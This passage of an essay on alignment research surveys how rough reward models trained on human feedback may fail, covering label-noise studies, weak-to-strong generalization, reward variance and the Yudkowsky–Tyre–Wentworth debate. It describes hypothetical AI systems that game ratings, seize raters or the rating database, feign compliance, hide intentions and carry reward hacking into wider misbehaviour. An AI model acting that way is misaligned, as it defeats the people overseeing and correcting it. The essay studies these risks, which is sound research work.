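Deployment arguably helps alignment research by funding feedback. Expert feedback on the present scale would be hard to finance without product revenue or investors who expect it, and model developers provided 91% of Mercor's income in early 2026. Deployment also exposes reward models to situations that nobody thought to test. Meta learned from live users that version 12's high scores were misleading, and user complaints can reveal errors that AI judges miss.

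Critics can answer that customers decide what feedback the money buys. Laboratories commission rubrics for financial models and slide decks because companies will pay for that work. It matters to alignment whether a policy hides its mistakes or behaves differently with vulnerable users, even if no one will pay to find out. The resulting data also stay with companies that have a commercial interest in what the data show.

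The claim about money is true, but not all spending on expert feedback is spending on alignment. Chiao's corrections make medical answers safer as well as more useful. A rubric for a fictional mining company's forecast mainly makes the model better at forecasts, although it could also teach honesty if it penalised invented figures. No laboratory has published how much of this spending goes to alignment.

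The evidence on whether deployment helps developers discover failures is also mixed. Deployment revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy but may also have helped cause it. Meta restricted its use of biased user signals, but its goal was still engagement, so this doesn't show whether it would have restricted a signal that raised engagement but harmed users.

The skew is easiest to see in published research. Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and Ye and Benton all used AI models in place of human raters. There were scientific reasons for this choice, but human labels in the same quantities would also have been too expensive for most research groups. As a result, the public knows much more about reward models trained on feedback from AI models than about those trained on feedback from doctors or lawyers working under deadline.

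A company could reduce this gap cheaply by publishing 5,000 expert comparisons of a current model's outputs, with the instructions and the time each rater took. This would cost about $170,000 in wages, or $250,000 including the vendor's share. The contract would have to permit publication from the start, and the experts would have to consent to it.

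## Whether a rough reward model can be good enough

No affordable amount of feedback will make a reward model match human judgement exactly, so developers have to decide how close is close enough. With today's assistants, they can often see the damage a reward model's errors cause and withdraw the policy, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. For a system far more capable than its raters, some writers on AI risk think a slightly wrong reward model would produce a slightly worse system, and others think it would be fatal. Both sides accept that raters make mistakes, but they disagree about what a network learns from flawed ratings and what a powerful system would do with it.

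### Picking out a concept the network already has

The optimistic argument is that a network pretrained to predict human writing well must already represent a good deal about people, including what they want. Feedback then only has to pick out the right concept from those the network already has, which takes far less information than teaching human values from nothing. Twenty reliable yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one concept among a million, if each answer rules out half of those remaining.

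The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a version of this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values, but nobody would know where in the simulation to look. Image networks, in contrast, often represent "tree" in a form as simple as one neuron or one direction in their internal activity. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" summarises what matters at a distance and leaves out details such as the position of each cell. Any predictor with limited capacity needs summaries of this kind, which he calls natural abstractions. He gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction also end up with a simple representation of human values.

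He was less hopeful about the next step, in which ratings have to point the system at that representation. Ratings record what raters approved of, so a network can also fit them by modelling the rating process, including its mistakes. Wentworth hoped the data would be too noisy for the network to learn that process, so it would instead use the concept of human values it already had, which would fit the ratings well enough. He gave this a 10–20% chance if the first step succeeded. His overall estimate for both steps was about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long term. These are one person's guesses, made two years before InstructGPT. Wentworth also warned that nobody would be able to tell for certain whether it had worked.

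The ratings would have to be good enough to identify human values but too poor to reveal the raters' mistakes, and Wentworth acknowledged that there might be no dataset that meets both conditions. A rough calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose a network adopts one explanation of the ratings over another once the data favour it by a million to one. Suppose also that in 90% of pairs, raters choose the better answer 73% of the time. In the other 10%, they choose a long answer 57% of the time because they overvalue length, although by their real values they would choose it only 38% of the time.

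The network would learn human values, as the developer wants, if it had between about 150 and 1,700 comparisons. With fewer, it would learn an unrelated concept that predicts an even split on every pair, and with more, it would learn a model of the raters that includes their taste for length. If 40% of the labels also flip at random, the range becomes about 3,900 to 44,000 comparisons. A developer with 10,000 comparisons would therefore be safer with the random flips than without them.

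But noise raises both limits by about the same factor, so the upper limit is still only about 12 times the lower. The range widens only if the raters' biases are rarer or smaller, or if the rating process is harder for the network to represent than human values are. Real networks don't compare explanations this neatly. Still, on Wentworth's account, collecting more data can do harm.

### How much noise a network can ignore

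The optimists' second piece of evidence is that neural networks can learn well from labels that are mostly wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding 100 random labels for every correct one. A random label is right a tenth of the time, so about 11 labels in 101 were correct, barely more than chance. The best network still classified more than 90% of new digits correctly. With ten random labels for each correct one, a network sorted small photographs into ten classes with 85% accuracy.

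The random labels mostly cancel out, but only in a much larger dataset. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when random labels outnumbered them by 10 to 1, and 10,000 when the ratio was 50 to 1. Including the random labels, the dataset grew about 23-fold, from 22,000 examples to 510,000. Under the square law for randomly flipped comparisons, it would grow about 21-fold, so deep networks seem to need roughly as much extra data as simple statistics suggests.

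In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved a matching result for certain kinds of network. With unlimited data, these networks become as accurate as any classifier can be, provided that all wrong labels are equally likely and the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 90% for ten digits but only 50% for comparisons, which have two possible labels.

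Rolnick and colleagues also tested wrong labels that favoured particular digits. The network still learned to classify digits well until the most common wrong label became almost as frequent as the right one. However, the errors never depended on what an individual image looked like. If someone labels every seven with a crossbar as a one, a network will learn that crossed sevens are ones. Raters who overvalue length make this kind of mistake. Where it makes the wrong label more common than the right one, neither the experiments nor the proof gives any reason to expect the model to learn the right one.

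### Why regular errors might be fatal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in the twentieth point of a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that predicts their ratings as well as possible must also predict these errors, and better training makes it predict them more accurately. A system that perfectly learned and maximised the ratings would seek out situations that people wrongly rate highly, and Yudkowsky concluded that this would kill the raters.

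In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), Eli Tyre asked why biased ratings should be fatal, since a reward model that was slightly off in a predictable direction would seem to lose only a little value. Wentworth agreed that small errors do little harm if the model is roughly right everywhere. If no score is wrong by more than 0.1 points, the model can overrate its highest-scoring answer by at most 0.1 and underrate the best answer by at most 0.1, so the highest-scoring answer is at most 0.2 points worse than the best one. This limit holds however hard anyone searches for high-scoring answers.

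The guarantee disappears if the model badly overrates even a few rare answers, because a strong search may find them. Wentworth thinks human ratings are far from what people want in many situations. He allowed one exception, that large errors among bad outcomes may do no harm as long as the model still scores those outcomes low. Tyre objected that a measure can also fail in ordinary cases, and described setting out to read as many pages a day as possible and ending up reading easier books.

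#### Whether enough examples can cover everything

Tyre's main argument for optimism was that enough labeled examples could constrain every feature of happiness that matters, even without defining happiness exactly. Suppose people label a trillion examples of happy and unhappy lives, including thousands of strange cases. Each example rules out some mistaken ideas of happiness, and the concept that remains might be vague only in ways that nobody minds. For instance, Tyre could accept a system that preferred happy people simulated on computers, but would be horrified by one that produced puppets that act happy and feel nothing.

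It is hard for the examples to settle every feature that matters. If there are a thousand such features and the examples settle each with 99.9% probability, independently of the others, the chance that they settle all of them is only 37%. Some features may also never vary in the examples. Everyone in a trillion ordinary human lives is conscious, so the network can't learn from the labels alone that consciousness matters and would have to get that from pretraining.

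#### What the system ends up pursuing

Wentworth accepted that an AI system would probably form a human-like concept of happiness, even without labels, and that things might turn out all right if the system really pursued it. But he objected that training on ratings would aim the system at the rating process instead, because pursuing high ratings earns more reward than pursuing happiness wherever the two differ during training. Once deployed, a powerful system might lock the raters into suits that press the thumbs-up button, or take over the database and fill it with approvals.

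Tyre replied that raters would severely punish any such behaviour if it came up in a simulated test. Wentworth answered that this would not remove the underlying goal. In the simulation, the real raters are outside and will mark the system down for seizing the simulated ones, so a system that pursues ratings behaves well. After deployment, it can seize the real raters, and the same goal then gives it a reason to. This can happen even if the system never planned a deception during training.

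The most useful point in the exchange may be Tyre's observation that a safe system must generalise by the right amount. A system trained on examples in which stabbing and shooting people are bad has to learn that harming people's bodies is bad in general, or it will find a method that no example covered. But it must not generalise further, to the rule that it should do whatever raters reward. Tyre thought the simpler rule against harm might take hold early, before the system could model its raters in any detail. Wentworth expected a general intelligence to rely less on such early habits and more on explicit planning towards a goal. Tyre pointed out that GPT-4 was already fairly general and might be closer to a pile of overlapping rules of thumb. Tyre eventually accepted Wentworth's argument provisionally, but doubted that anyone can predict much about superintelligent systems.

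Yudkowsky's conclusion concerns a system that maximises ratings, and Wentworth noted that it leaves open whether training would produce such a system. Current methods start from a pretrained policy, penalise departures from it and stop early, so they fall far short of searching all possible behaviour for the highest rating. But pretraining also teaches a network how people can be fooled, and nobody has shown how much KL divergence from the pretrained policy a capable policy would need to exploit that knowledge. A commenter on the dialogue found the optimistic arguments sensible for training like ChatGPT's, but not for systems that keep finding and using new information on their own.

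#### A first step towards better methods

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments, defends human feedback but does not claim it will be enough. He expects simple versions to run into serious trouble, because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well only until it can no longer be stopped. He thinks it is very unclear whether these problems will become fatal before AI has transformed society, including alignment research. He argues that debate and recursive reward modelling also require learning from expensive human judgements, so researchers had to get the basic method working first. A working version also lets them produce and study realistic failures.

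On this view, a rough reward model only has to be good enough to help build its replacement. Critics say that the method also made language models easier to sell and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano thinks that effect was small. He also thinks existing arguments make deceptive AI plausible but can't justify 90% confidence in it, and that experiments are needed to settle the question.

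### Weak supervisors and stronger models

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for a way to run such an experiment before superhuman systems exist. At OpenAI, they let a small model play the part of the human rater and a larger one the part of the superhuman system. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those flawed labels. They then measured

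share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the student is the large model trained on flawed labels, and the ceiling is the same model's accuracy when trained on correct ones. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only imitated its supervisor would recover nothing.

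On 22 language tasks, students nearly always beat their supervisors. GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. The team also tried adding a loss term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. Where supervisor and student differed most, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. These results support the view that weak labels can draw out knowledge a model already has.

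Results were much worse for reward modelling. On the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training students on the text of the answers first, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment raised recovery to 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels, which a developer supervising a superhuman system wouldn't have. Passing labels through models of intermediate size, which helped on chess puzzles, did not help here. Even recovering the whole gap would only have matched a reward model trained on ordinary human comparisons, with whatever biases those contain.

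Burns and colleagues don't know why reward modelling was so much harder than the other tasks. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because the student was learning the supervisor's mistakes.

#### Errors that are easy to copy

Their smaller experiments tested Yudkowsky's point more directly. In one, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes perfectly, and it did hardly any better than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. The difference must therefore come from how predictable the errors were.

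In another test, every question included a sentence stating what the supervisor thought, which made imitation trivial. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the extra confidence term.

Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to do so. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for future systems. Nobody had pretrained these students on text written by small language models, so their supervisors' mistakes were unfamiliar. A future system pretrained on human writing will have learned to predict human mistakes very well, and may be more like the students that were given their supervisor's answers. Burns and colleagues call this a major reason their results could be too optimistic.

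Pretraining data also contain human answers to many of the test tasks, whereas a superhuman system's most important knowledge may appear nowhere in human text and may be harder to draw out. The team partly addressed this by testing image models pretrained without labels. An old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised a newer model that could reach 74.9% when trained on correct labels. Trained on the old classifier's labels, the newer model reached 64.2%, closing 42% of the gap. This supports the idea that labels can bring out knowledge never stated in the training data, though sorting photographs is very different from judging a superhuman plan.

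The experiments also measured only accuracy. Nobody trained a policy against the resulting reward models, so we can't tell from the results whether a policy would learn to exploit a student's remaining errors.

Later theory reaches similar conclusions about when this approach works. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak model's quality and the training objective, and warns that training the strong model for too long makes it fit the weak model's errors. For one class of problems, the paper proves under certain assumptions that the strong model outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The strong model therefore has to depart from its supervisor's labels to improve on them. But if the assumptions fail, disagreement doesn't prove improvement, and a developer who can't check the answers would struggle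 to know whether the assumptions hold.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure of a reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

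Suppose a policy gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise. Without a KL penalty, the push towards A at each training step is proportional to

p(1 − p) × [r(A) − r(B)]

With p = 0.5, a reward model that scores A 1 point higher gives a push of 0.25, and one that scores A 0.01 higher gives a push of 0.0025. Both rank the answers correctly, but the second takes 100 times as long to have the same effect. Multiplying its scores by 100 would fix this. It wouldn't help a reward model that has large score differences only for answers the policy never gives, because those differences would grow as well.

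Razin and colleagues measure this separation with the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as 1 over the cube root of the initial variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer, however accurate the reward model is. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another.

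The main experiment trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used an existing reward model's scores as the gold reward. One proxy reward had a variance of 0.63 and ranked the policy's answers correctly only 66% of the time. Another proxy was the gold reward with its scores squeezed together, which kept every ranking correct but reduced the variance from 0.26 to 0.11. The gold reward rose much more slowly when the policy was trained on the squeezed version than when it was trained on the less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy even raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself.

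After one pass, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models.

A developer with a small training budget may therefore do better with a rough reward model that separates answers clearly than with a more accurate one that barely does. But the advantage doesn't last. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own scores the most but was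 too inaccurate to raise the gold reward as much. For best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Razin and colleagues measured how fast a policy improves, using reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and an AI system to supply the true reward. Their results weaken the case for judging reward models by accuracy alone. They have little bearing on Yudkowsky's concern, because a reward model that improves a policy quickly could also lead a powerful policy to the reward model's worst errors just as fast.

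### When exploiting rewards leads to other misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that learning to exploit a rough reward model can also change how a system behaves on other tasks, which would do more harm than padded or flattering answers. A reward model gives the same score to many different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. After enough such cases, a policy may learn a general strategy of working out what the evaluator rewards, separately from what the task requires. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that such strategies can develop into hiding intentions and feigning compliance, and can survive later safety training.

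That strategy resembles the outcome Wentworth predicted, a system aimed at the rating process. If the strategy is common, a developer can't assume that a known flaw in a reward model will do only limited harm, even when the flaw is trivial.

In late 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment of this kind, in which a model that learned to exploit its rewards also began to misbehave more widely. The rewards came from coding tasks, not from a model of human preferences. Cheating on a coding task can mean deliberately defeating a test, which a model could easily associate with dishonesty in general. Adding a few unnecessary paragraphs because raters like long answers has no such obvious link to dishonesty. The study therefore doesn't show that every flaw in a rough reward model leads to wider misbehavior.

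It also can't show how a far more capable system would behave. Such a system might distinguish a badly designed test from its wider duties and so generalise less, or it might hide its misbehaviour from the people checking for it. A more direct experiment for preference models would train one policy to exploit a reward model's bias towards long answers, a second to exploit its bias towards flattery, and a third to exploit its bias towards answers with hidden mistakes. Researchers could then test all three for deception on unrelated tasks.
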